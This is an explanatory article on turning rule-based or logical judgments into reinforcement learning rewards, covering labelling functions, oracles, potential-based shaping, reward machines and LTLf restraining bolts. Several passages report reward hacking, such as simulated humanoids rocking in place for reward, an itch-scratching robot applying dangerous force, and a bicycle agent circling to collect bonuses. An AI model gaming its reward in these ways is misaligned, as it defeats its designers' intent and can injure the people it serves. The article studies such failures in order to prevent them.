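# Using external logical or rule-based judgments to shape a reinforcement learning agent's reward

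## How a rule's verdict becomes part of an agent's reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Usually a programmer writes the reward as a formula over measurements. The methods described here replace part or all of that formula with explicit rules. An outside program turns what happened into symbols, a logic program or similar tool applies the rules to those symbols, and the result becomes a number that the agent learns from. These methods are attractive partly because people already write down much of what they want from machines as rules, such as traffic law or hospital procedure, and rarely as formulas.

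### The learning problem

At each step, the agent in state s picks an action a, moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and receives a reward r(s, a, s′). The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent's policy is how it chooses an action in each state. The agent usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the reward function and has to discover both by acting.

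Its aim is a high total over time, the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts for 7.29. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

Many algorithms learn a policy by estimating Q-values. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. In Q-learning, a classic example, the agent keeps a table of estimates. After each step it moves the entry for (s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. If the agent keeps visiting every pair of state and action, the estimates converge to the optimal values, and it can then simply pick the action with the highest entry in each state. Large problems need a neural network in place of the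 table.

The agent learns about its designer's wishes only through the reward r. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reward Machines* that someone must program the reward function even when the agent acts in the real world.

### Why hand-written rewards go wrong

Driving, for example, is hard to score with a single number, because the quality of a drive depends on progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, passenger comfort and the effects on everyone outside the car. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 publications on self-driving cars and found near-universal flaws in their reward functions. In 13 of them, the designers rewarded the outcomes they wanted but also added rewards for how they thought a car should drive, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Such additions can backfire. One publication's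 penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

Experts make such mistakes in toy problems too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world, where a simulated creature should spend as many steps as possible well fed and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote a reward function whose optimal policy departed significantly from what they intended. A reward function fails at this task, for example, if it rewards quenched thirst at least as much as a full stomach, because the best policy is then to walk to the water and keep drinking. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the experts' tendency to grade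 each step on its own merits, when the algorithm maximises the discounted sum of rewards.

Reward design remains difficult even with newer tools. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) still describes it as largely restricted to experts. Large language models can now write reward code that typically far surpasses what humans write, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). In that paper, researchers from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic compared six published methods and built two better ones. But on simulated care tasks and humanoid robots, none of the methods they evaluated consistently produced behaviour that was both successful and natural. The benchmarks' own rewards also had loopholes. Two scripted humanoids earned at least 75% of the reward for walking or crawling by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A robot trained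 to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point applied more than 3 kilonewtons to the patient's arm, enough to cause severe pain. Researchers use the term reward hacking for earning high reward in unintended ways like these.

Reward formulas are also hard to read. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, a chapter on agents that buy, store and consume electricity, argues for rules mainly because regulators, domain experts and lay users cannot easily tell from a mathematical function which behaviour it rewards. Some judgments are also simpler to express in symbols than in arithmetic. If the rules are in a separate module, a person can read, correct or replace one without changing the learning algorithm.

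Machine ethics researchers, who study how to get autonomous systems to behave ethically, usually intervene by changing the agent's reward, with or without explicit rules. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) lists 22 papers that modify the reward function and eight that modify the policy.

Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) write in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* that describing a task in abstract steps is often easier than writing a conventional reward function, but that specifying any non-trivial task is challenging and error-prone. For instance, a designer may require one event to come before another when the reverse order would sometimes be quicker. The agent then learns the slower order because the specification rewards it.

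### From a step to a verdict to a number

For example, a cleaning robot might earn a reward of 1 for each step it spends cleaning. Its designer adds a rule that if the floor is wet, the robot must not drive fast. Four parts connect this rule to what the robot learns.

The labelling function is a program that maps a step to the set of symbolic facts true of it. Formally, it is L: S × A × S → 2^P, where P is a fixed list of propositions and 2^P is the set of all subsets of P; some researchers label states alone. The robot's sensors produce raw readings of moisture and wheel speed, and the labelling function turns them into {wet_floor, fast} using thresholds that someone has to choose. The rules cannot use any distinction that the labels lose, which is why *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires labels that preserve enough of the history to determine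 the reward. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, object that the user has to write a suitable labelling function for each environment and task, and they propose formulas that apply directly to the raw observation.

The symbolic oracle is the external module that applies the rules to the labels. For the robot, this takes a single if-statement that checks whether wet_floor and fast are both true, since the rule forbids that combination. More complex reasoning software becomes worthwhile when there are many rules with exceptions. The system in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) translates the current state and the applicable norms into a logic of obligations in which one rule can override another. A theorem prover then derives the conclusions that determine whether the agent is punished.

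What the oracle returns is the verdict, in this case "violation". A learning algorithm cannot add a word to a sum, so a conversion rule maps verdicts to numbers: −5 for "violation" and 0 for "no violation". The number joins the task reward, and the robot learns from

1 + (−5) = −4.

The robot then learns from this reward as it would from any other. Suppose the Q-value for driving fast on this wet spot starts at 0, each update moves the estimate halfway to its target, and, for simplicity, all later rewards are zero. The estimate falls to −2 after the first violation, to −3 after the second, and on towards −4. The estimate for driving slowly climbs towards 1, so the robot comes to prefer driving slowly. The penalty also lowers the value of earlier choices, discounted by γ for each step. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for a violation three steps ahead adds about −3.6 to the value of the present choice,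 so a robot that needs three steps to brake can learn to slow down before it reaches the puddle.

The −5 penalty discourages speed on the wet floor but does not forbid it. If speed there added more than 5 to the return, the best policy would be to break the rule. The number of verdicts matters as much as their size. Suppose the puddle is four metres long, and both one and two metres per step count as fast. An agent moving one metre per step collects four penalties on its way across, while an agent moving two metres per step collects only two, even though it breaks the rule more badly. Sensible grades for each step can therefore add up to a poor objective, a mistake that Booth and colleagues observed among their experts and that using rules does not prevent.

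### Choices in the interface

Working systems differ in how they fill in the four parts. The robot's version is about the simplest there is.

| Choice | Options | Cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Information available to the oracle | the agent's own observation; the full state or separate sensors | own sensors |
| Form of the verdict | yes or no; a grade; a probability; a proof or an error trace | yes or no |
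| Timing | after each step; at the end of a run | each step |
| Memory of past events | none; in the oracle; in the agent | none |
| Conversion to a number | a fixed amount; a ratio or weighted sum; a separate count | −5, added to the task reward |
| Agent's access to the rule | none; its current stage; the full rule | none |

The oracle can have facts that the agent lacks. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot has data on where the items and guests are. The rule is that each guest gets exactly one drink and one snack, and that minors get no alcohol. Compliance therefore depends on each guest's identity, age and what they have already received, and only the oracle has those facts. The robot can still learn to conform as far as possible, because both sets of facts describe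 the same world and the rewards reflect the connection between them. In the electricity chapter, by contrast, the rules use exactly the observation that the agent received.

Verdicts finer than yes or no need more than two possible numerical values. In the same chapter, an action has several components, such as buying and storing energy, and the oracle grades each one moral, immoral or neutral. The resulting number is the share of moral grades among the non-neutral ones, so one moral and two immoral grades give 1/3. An action with only neutral grades gets 0.5. *Domain Informed Oracle for Reinforcement Learning* (Rahmouni and Reis, 2022) uses probabilities instead. In its basic version, if the logic program infers a crash with probability 0.25, the reward falls by 0.25.

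A designer can also keep the verdict separate from the task reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a design by Neufeld in which the agent learns two Q-functions, one for expected reward and one for expected violations. The agent first narrows its choice to the actions with the fewest expected violations, then compares their expected rewards. The cleaning robot's −4 would be split back into a reward of 1 and one violation, and no amount of extra speed could make up for the violation.

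A rule that refers to the past requires memory. For example, "After crossing a wet floor, stay off the carpet until the wheels are dry" cannot be checked against the labels of a single step, but the reward in an MDP depends only on the current step. The usual solution is a small automaton that reads the labels at each step and records which stage of the rule the agent has reached. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat that stage, u, as part of the state, so the policy chooses an action based on the pair (s, u) and the standard algorithms apply again. In the restraining-bolt design, the agent receives the stage from outside as an extra feature; without it, the agent could not act differently before and after crossing the wet floor. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) notes that an agent that can compute the labels itself does not need this feature, because it can run the automaton on its own.

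Some rules can only be judged once a run is over. For these, De Giacomo and colleagues use a special proposition, Done, that becomes true in the final configuration and lets a formula give its reward only then. This makes rewards sparser, which can make them hard to learn from.

Researchers disagree about whether the agent should have access to the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues hide the formulas from the agent, which learns their effect through the rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide the rule, since a programmer has already written it. If an agent can read in the specification that delivering coffee means first fetching it and then reaching the office, it can learn the two stages separately. In their experiments, agents with access to this kind of structure learned from fewer samples.

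### What the verdicts are for

Researchers use such verdicts in five ways. In reward shaping, the task reward already defines success, and the verdicts guide exploration towards it. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) cautions that this requires care to avoid changing the underlying problem. Other researchers use rules to define the task itself, in formalisms such as reward machines (finite-state machines that read labels and output rewards) or LTLf, a temporal logic for runs that end. In machine ethics, rules are used to judge an agent's actions against moral values or norms, often alongside an ordinary task. For language models that write proofs or programs, a proof checker or solver can supply the verdict, and its acceptance can be the whole reward. The fifth approach moves rules out of the reward and into a shield, a module that blocks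 forbidden actions before the agent takes them.

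## Rules as hints that speed up learning

Many tasks give a reward only at the end. In DoorKey, one of the test tasks in Murari, Veronese and Meli's *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), an agent has to find the key that fits a locked door, open the door and walk to a goal square. It receives between 0.1 and 1 at the goal, depending on how long it took, and nothing before then. An untrained agent that moves more or less at random therefore can't tell that picking up the right key was progress, but a person who knows the task could give it that information in one rule.

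Reward shaping turns a rule into small rewards along the way, so the agent learns the task sooner or with fewer accidents. Rahmouni and Reis give the example of a self-driving car that loses reward only when it crashes, so it has to crash to learn to avoid crashing. A reward function that predicts the car's path for the next few seconds can penalise the car before it crashes.

### The Domain Informed Oracle

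Rahmouni and Reis wrote their Domain Informed Oracle in ProbLog, a version of the logic programming language Prolog in which facts and rules carry probabilities. They tested it on a 100 × 100 grid with moving obstacles, where the agent must reach the bottom-right corner without colliding.

The oracle's world rules describe how the obstacles and the agent move. At each step, an obstacle moves up, down, left or right, or stays put, each with a probability of 0.2, and the agent makes the move it chose. The rules draw on a knowledge base of facts. Some are permanent, such as the speed of one square per step, while the positions of the agent and the obstacles change.

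ProbLog derives what Rahmouni and Reis call labels from the rules and facts. These are verdicts, unlike the labels that a labelling function produces. The grid world has only one, "crash", which means that the agent and an obstacle land on the same square. To find the probability of a crash, ProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the ways the uncertain facts could turn out that include one. If the agent steps onto a square that a single neighbouring obstacle might also enter, the probability is 0.2.

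The translation unit connects the logic program to the learning algorithm. It writes the current positions into the knowledge base, and it converts the verdicts into a number:

r_oracle = (1/S) · Σ Pr(L | s, a) · I(L)

R = r_task + α · r_oracle

The sum runs over all labels L. I(L) is +1 if the label is desirable and −1 if it is undesirable, S is the number of possible states, and α is a weight that the designer chooses.

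In the paper's example, an agent steps right to escape a predator. The step succeeds with probability 0.9, which is desirable. With probability 0.1, the agent's parts fail, it stays where it is, and the predator eats it. The sum is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, before dividing by S and multiplying by α.

Rahmouni and Reis divide by S to keep the hints collected over many steps from outweighing the reward at the end. This works only if α is small and the agent does not take far more than S steps.

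In the test, the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for running out of steps, and each step had a small cost. It learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Rahmouni and Reis tried five weights, with obstacles on 5% and on 10% of the board. An α of 0 means that the agent received no hints. The trained agents earned these mean rewards per episode, with standard deviations:

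| α | Obstacles on 5% of the board | Obstacles on 10% of the board |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 ± 0.42 | 0.41 ± 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 ± 0.00 | −0.29 ± 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.10 ± 0.96 | 0.39 ± 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.82 ± 0.38 | 0.84 ± 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.76 ± 0.50 | −0.59 ± 0.81 |

No weight was best on both boards. The best weight on the emptier board, 0.5, gave a negative mean reward on the fuller one. With a weight of 3, the agent did better than the agent without hints on both boards, but only by 0.02 on the emptier one, which is very little given how much the rewards varied.

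The hints may have been too small to matter. If S counts just the 10,000 squares of the board, a 0.2 chance of a crash lowers the agent's reward by 0.00018 at α = 9 and by 0.00001 at α = 0.5. A penalty of 0.00001 seems unlikely to turn a mean reward of 0.41 into −0.29, so chance during training probably explains much of the difference between weights.

On the fuller board, the agents with weights of 3 and 9 had also not levelled off by the end of training. The paper gives the number of training frames as 180,000 in one place and 250,000 in another, and the number of test episodes as either 100 or 1,000. The results were slightly more encouraging during training, when the agent with α = 1 crashed less often on the fuller board than the agent without hints. Rahmouni and Reis call the improvements minimal and add that the weight is one more setting the programmer has to find by trial and error.

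### Hints that cannot change the best policy

Larger hints carry a different risk, that the agent will pursue them instead of the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a well-known case from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

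A two-state example is enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose γ = 0.9. In state A the agent can end the task for a reward of 1, or it can step to state B, from which it can only step back to A. The designer regards B as a good place to explore and pays a bonus of 0.3 on each entry. An agent that goes back and forth forever collects 0.3 on every second step:

0.3 + 0.81 × 0.3 + 0.81² × 0.3 + … = 0.3 / 0.19 ≈ 1.58

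That is more than the 1 for finishing, so the best policy is never to finish. Any bonus above 0.19 has this effect.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that an added reward must have to rule this out. The designer first gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is then

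F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that adding this reward leaves the task's optimal policies unchanged for any choice of Φ. The converse also holds. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states that, apart from a simple rescaling of the reward, no other reward added to transitions is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment or the task reward. A bonus of another form may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer would have to show that separately.

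Let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 0.3. Entering B now gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.3 − 0 = 0.27, and leaving it gives 0.9 × 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The second reward arrives one step later and is discounted by a factor of 0.9, so the total reward for the round trip is 0.27 + 0.9 × (−0.3) = 0. The total for looping endlessly is also 0, while the total for finishing at once is 1.

The same cancellation happens along every path. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second adds γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which becomes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, so the two terms with Φ(s₁) cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). The agent gets this amount no matter what it does, so the amount cannot affect which policy is best. Klassen points out that the argument covers every policy, not only the optimal ones, so a nearly optimal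 policy also stays nearly optimal.

When a run ends, no later step cancels the last potential. If a time limit stopped the run at B, the agent would keep its 0.27. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore also require a potential of zero in every terminal state, including the state where a time limit cuts off a training run.

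The guarantee does not cover the Domain Informed Oracle because its term is not a difference of potentials. The term depends on how likely a verdict is at the current step, and no later step cancels it. In the predator example, an agent that keeps running would collect 0.8 per step (before scaling) even if it made no progress. The crash label in the grid world only produces penalties, so the agent cannot collect a bonus by looping, but the label still changes the task. If the oracle's probabilities are accurate, its term has much the same effect on the expected return as raising the crash penalty from 1 to 1 + α/S. The agent should then accept a slightly longer detour to avoid the same danger. A designer may well want this, but the term is then part of the objective and not just a hint.

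The same concern applies to reward code written by language models. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed finish. Giving each bonus only once, when the agent reaches a milestone, stops it from accumulating but can still change which runs the agent prefers.

Rules can supply a potential instead of a bonus. In DoorKey, a designer could set Φ to 0.3 whenever the rules imply that the agent holds the right key. Picking up the key would earn a reward, dropping it would bring a penalty, and an agent that repeatedly did both would gain nothing. Ng and colleagues used a potential of this kind in a grid where the agent has to collect numbered flags in order, estimating the remaining distance from the number of flags already collected. Researchers have also derived potentials from temporal-logic formulas and from the stages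 of a reward machine.

### Safe hints can still be poor ones

The theorem does not cover how fast the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) helps explain why. If an agent keeps its Q-values in a table, adding F to the reward has the same effect on learning as starting every entry for state s at Φ(s) instead of zero. Bahrpeyma notes that the agent's behaviour is also identical, as long as it picks actions by comparing their Q-values within a state. The hint therefore sets starting values that experience gradually overwrites, and its usefulness depends on the other numbers in the table.

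Müller and Kudenko show how much the initial Q-values matter, using a 25 × 25 grid in which the agent has to get from one corner to the opposite one. They used the true optimal value of each state as the potential, which should be the best advice. Every optimal action then gets a total reward of exactly zero, and every other action gets less. When all Q-values started at zero, the agent learned quickly but took much longer to converge. When they started at 1 or at −1, it failed to converge within 100,000 steps.

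The starting Q-values matter because the agent compares each reward with its current estimate. If every Q-value starts at 1, even the optimal action earns less than estimated, and the agent has to try all the others first. With a starting value of −1, the first mediocre action it tries earns more than estimated, so the agent repeats it. A starting value of 0.01 solved the problem because only the optimal actions then stayed close to the highest value in the table.

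Even a good potential can penalise progress. With γ = 0.9, moving from a state with potential 0.9 to one with potential 0.95 gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.9 = −0.045. The penalty cancels out over the whole run, but early in training it discourages the agent from taking a useful step. Müller and Kudenko correct this by adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, chosen to fit the initial Q-values and the usual task reward. They do not shift terminal states, so the agent may at first overvalue or undervalue ending the run.

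### Hints outside the reward

Some recent systems leave the reward unchanged and use the rules to influence which actions the agent tries. Bad rules then cannot change which policy is optimal, but they can keep the agent from finding that policy.

*SymDQN* (2025) adds several logical modules to an agent that learns Q-values with a neural network. The modules use Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that assigns logical formulas degrees of truth so that a network can learn from them. The complete design improved the agent's performance. The researchers also tested different combinations of modules in an ablation study. The ActionFilter module, which discards unpromising actions before the agent chooses, raised the score, but the ActionReasoner module, which brings logical axioms about actions into the network's training, lowered it.

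*Symbolic Knowledge Transfer for Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) reuses rules learned in a small DoorKey grid to train agents in larger ones. One rule suggests picking up a key if it matches the door's colour and the agent is not carrying a key. The agent favours the suggested actions when it explores at random. When it follows its Q-values, it first multiplies them by a factor slightly above 1, with a larger factor for suggested actions. This relies on Q-values being positive, since a larger factor would push a negative one further down. Both effects weaken as training goes on.

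In an 8 × 8 grid with four keys, rescaling the Q-values and biasing exploration each beat an agent without rules. Rescaling alone was almost as good as the full system, while biased exploration alone gave a faster start but a smaller gain overall. The agent did worse when Veronese and colleagues set the level of trust in the rules close to the maximum, because rules from a 5 × 5 grid with a single key are not entirely reliable in a larger grid. Applying the rules added at most about 5% to the training time. In a 16 × 16 grid with four keys, every method they tested performed poorly, including their own.

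Murari and colleagues extended the idea to PPO and compared two ways of using the rules. One raises the probability of suggested actions while the agent gathers experience. The other adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to pull the policy towards the rules. Biasing the actions worked best where exploration was hardest, and it was the only method to come close to the optimum in the 16 × 16 grid with four keys. The extra loss term gave the highest returns on the harder tasks in a simulated office, but it did worse than plain PPO in a task with moving balls. Keeping the weight of this term constantly high often suppressed exploration the agent needed, and a weight that faded during training gave the best balance.

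They also trained an agent that received the same rules as rewards. It got a small bonus or penalty for each action, depending on whether the rules suggested it, and further rewards for progress through the task. In the 8 × 8 grid with four keys, this agent's task return stayed at zero throughout training, while both other methods reached a high return. Bonuses for individual actions are not differences of potentials, so the agent may have learned to collect them instead of finishing the task, like the one that shuttles between A and B. Murari and colleagues also tuned PPO's main settings only on the smallest grids. In one of the ball tasks, the agent with rule-based rewards did better than plain PPO. The failure in DoorKey is therefore stronger evidence against these particular bonuses than against shaping in general.

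## Rules as the definition of the task

Reward shaping adds to an existing reward for success, but often the environment provides none. A designer who wants a robot to bring coffee to an office has to specify what counts as a delivery, and can do so with rules. Most such definitions refer to past events. For example, the robot should earn a reward for reaching the office only if it has already picked up coffee.

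### Rewards attached to formulas

In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) attached rewards to formulas of a temporal logic, whose statements can refer to different points in time. Their formulas cannot refer to the future, since they wanted rewards to depend on what has already happened. The logic adds four operators to "and", "or" and "not": "previously" (one step ago), "once" (at some point so far), "always" (at every point so far) and "since". A task is a list of formulas φᵢ, each with a reward rᵢ. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the rewards whose formulas are true of the history so far.

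Small differences between formulas can change which behavior is rewarded. The formula "delivered and once requested" rewards every delivery after a request, even if there was only one request. To reward only the first cup, the designer has to add the condition that no coffee has been delivered since the request. A set of formulas can also reward speed. With three formulas, the robot earns r₁ + r₂ + r₃ if the coffee arrives one step after the request, r₂ + r₃ after two steps and r₃ after three.

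Standard algorithms for MDPs cannot handle rewards that depend on history, so Bacchus and colleagues wrote an algorithm that adds the relevant part of the history to each state. Suppose P and Q are the only propositions, and the agent earns a reward whenever Q is true now and P was true two steps ago. Every state must then record whether P was true one step ago, and the states where Q is true must also record whether P was true two steps ago. The four original states become 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12. In the worst case the number of states grows exponentially, because a reward for P having been true n steps ago requires a record of P over the last n steps, which can take 2ⁿ forms.

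### Reward machines

Bacchus and colleagues worked on planning, where the transition probabilities are known. Toro Icarte and colleagues brought the idea to agents that learn by trial and error, and they made the memory an explicit part of the task description. Their reward machine consists of

- a finite set of states U, with an initial state u₀,
- a set of terminal states F,
- a transition function δᵤ: U × 2^P → U ∪ F, which takes the current machine state and the current label and gives the next machine state,
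- a reward function δᵣ: U × 2^P → ℝ, which gives the reward for that transition.

This is the simple version. In the general version, each machine state outputs a whole reward function over (s, a, s′), so the reward can also depend on details the labels leave out, such as how much force a robot applies.

Their running example is a grid with a coffee station, an office and some decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The agent should fetch coffee and deliver it to the office without breaking anything. The machine needs two non-terminal states, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "has coffee". A run might look like this:

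| Step | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | { } | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | {office} | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | { } | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | {office} | u₁ → end | 1 |

A decoration in the label at any step would have ended the run with a reward of 0.

The agent enters the office at steps 2 and 5 but earns a reward only at step 5, so the reward is not a function of the agent's position and action. It does become one if the state is the pair (s, u). The pairs form a new decision process, called the product, with

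p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

r′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

The right-hand side depends on nothing before the current pair, so the product is an ordinary MDP. The equivalence theorem states that any policy over pairs has the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original task with its reward machine. An algorithm that finds an optimal policy for the product therefore also solves the original task. The product's state space is up to |U| times as large as the original.

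### Learning with the machine

Q-learning works on the product unchanged, but it wastes information. At step 2 of the run above, the agent learns only that walking to the office without coffee earns nothing. Since the program has access to δᵤ and δᵣ, it can compute that the same move would have earned 1 in machine state u₁.

Toro Icarte and colleagues use this in a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real step, the learning algorithm receives one experience for every machine state ū:

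(s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū, L(s, a, s′)), s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)))

By the time the agent first finds coffee, it may already have learned the way to the office. CRM still converges to an optimal policy when the agent keeps its Q-values in a table, because the invented experiences follow the true transition probabilities. An earlier version, QRM, keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. The two versions are identical when they use tables, but with neural networks, CRM trains one large network and QRM trains several small ones.

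Another method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), learns a separate policy for each transition in the machine and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. It can settle on a poor solution because each lower-level policy is trained to finish its own stage as fast as possible. For example, the agent goes to the nearest coffee station even if another one would make the whole trip shorter.

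Reward shaping can also use a potential derived from the machine. The program treats the machine as a small MDP whose actions are the labels, and computes the value of each machine state. With γ = 0.9, u₁ has value 1 and u₀ has value 0.9. Each state's potential is the negative of its value, and terminal states have potential 0. The agent then earns an extra 0.09 for each step it stays in u₀ and 0.1 for each step it stays in u₁, which gives it a slight incentive to fetch the coffee. But it also earns an extra 0.9 immediately if it breaks a decoration in u₀, because this ends the run. The discounted extras add up to 0.9 in any run that ends, so the best policy stays the same, but an agent early in training may well be misled.

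The baseline in the experiments was a standard algorithm run on the product. It had access to the current machine state but not to δᵤ or δᵣ, so the comparison isolates the benefit of knowing the machine's structure. Toro Icarte and colleagues ran 60 trials with four tasks in the office grid. CRM quickly learned to solve all four optimally and far outperformed the baseline. HRM learned faster at first but converged to worse policies. CRM's lead over the baseline was even larger in a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks. Shaping helped the baseline and CRM in both grids but not in environments with continuous states.

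They also trained a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints to run back and forth between two points. It earned a reward of 1,000 per lap and had 1,000 steps. By the end of training, it completed about nine laps with CRM. With HRM it completed about six, because it ran at full speed to each turning point and overshot. The baseline did no better than a random policy even after 30 million steps. In another task, designed to suit HRM, the robot had to reach a distant point and was rewarded only there. With HRM it got there in under 90 steps. CRM took 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable, since the invented experiences, like the real ones, rarely contained a reward.

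These methods need less experience but more computing time. In the office grid with a single task, the baseline took 2.5 seconds, CRM 11.9 and HRM 16.1. With all ten crafting tasks, the baseline took 1.3 minutes, CRM 49.2 and HRM 62.4. The extra computation is worthwhile when each step takes a lot of time or money, as on a physical robot.

### Formulas for runs that end

Drawing a machine by hand becomes difficult when a task has many conditions. A designer can write a formula instead and have a program build the machine. LTLf, linear temporal logic over finite traces, is a common choice. Unlike the logic of Bacchus and colleagues, it describes what happens from a given step forwards, to the end of the run.

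| Formula | True at a step if |
|---|---|
| ○φ ("next") | there is a next step, and φ is true there |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ is true now or at a later step, and φ is true at every step before that |
| ◇φ ("eventually") | φ is true now or at a later step |
| □φ ("always") | φ is true now and at every later step |

The coffee task becomes ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office) ∧ □¬decoration.

The end of the run needs some care. Take the cleaning robot's rule about staying off the carpet after a wet floor until its wheels are dry. An obvious translation is □(wet_floor → (¬carpet U dry)). But "until" requires the wheels to become dry at some point. If the run ends while they are still wet, the robot has violated the formula without ever touching the carpet. The designer has to add the alternative that the robot stays off the carpet for the rest of the run:

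□(wet_floor → ((¬carpet U dry) ∨ □¬carpet))

Every LTLf formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it. The automaton for the carpet rule needs only three states: wheels dry, wheels wet and rule broken. The automata for the two versions of the formula differ only in whether "wheels wet" is an accepting state. Once the designer attaches a reward to the accepting states, the automaton works as a reward machine, and the product construction applies.

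De Giacomo and colleagues note that the automaton may be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. The usual construction first builds a nondeterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula, and making it deterministic can cause a second exponential increase. This is the worst case, and many practical rules, like the one about the carpet, produce small automata.

LTLf cannot express every pattern that a finite automaton can recognise. For example, it has no formula for "p is true at every second step, whatever happens in between". De Giacomo and colleagues therefore also allow LDLf, an extension that includes regular expressions and can express all of these patterns.

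### The restraining bolt

A reward machine usually defines the whole task. De Giacomo and colleagues instead add formulas to an agent that already has a task of its own. They named their design after the restraining bolts in Star Wars, devices that limit a droid's actions to a set of desired behaviours. Formally, a restraining bolt is a pair

RB = ⟨𝓛, {(φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ)}⟩

where 𝓛 is the set of possible truth assignments to the bolt's own propositions, each φᵢ is an LTLf or LDLf formula over these propositions, and rᵢ is the reward for satisfying it. The agent receives its usual reward plus rᵢ for every formula whose automaton is in an accepting state. It also receives the current states q₁, …, qₘ of the automata. A formula such as □¬decoration is true from the start of the run until someone breaks something, so it would pay out at every step unless the designer ties the payment to the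 end of the run.

The agent does not observe the bolt's propositions. These propositions and the agent's features can come from different sensors and designers, and nobody has to write down how they relate. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that it is enough to learn a policy over Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S, the automaton states and the agent's own state, without the bolt's propositions.

One step of the proof assumes, not always correctly, that the hidden facts don't affect what happens next, given the agent's state and the automaton states. In the party experiment, the robot could not tell who was a minor, but the guests sat in fixed places, so it could learn which seat should get no alcohol. If the guests changed seats between runs, it would have to guess.

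The experiments covered several combinations of agents and bolts:

- In the video game Breakout, the agent observed only the paddle and the ball, while the bolt tracked the bricks and required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. An agent that could also shoot at the bricks trained for five minutes on a 4 × 6 wall. One that could only move the paddle trained for an hour on a 4 × 5 wall.
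- In Sapientino, an educational game, a robot had to visit coloured cells on a 5 × 7 grid in a given order of colours. A robot that could move in any direction trained for three minutes on a version with two cells per colour. A robot that had to turn before moving trained for an hour on a version with three.
- In the party task, with two guests and four deliveries, the robot learned to follow the rule after about a minute of simulation.

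All of these agents learned policies that satisfied their formulas, even in Breakout, which does not quite meet the proof's assumption because the ball's path depends on bricks that the agent cannot see. The researchers also reused the Sapientino agent for ten tasks in a Minecraft-like world, changing little more than its actions and its bolt. The experiments show that separate representations can work, but they give little evidence of how reliably or how quickly, because the researchers chose each time limit so that the agent would always find a compliant policy.

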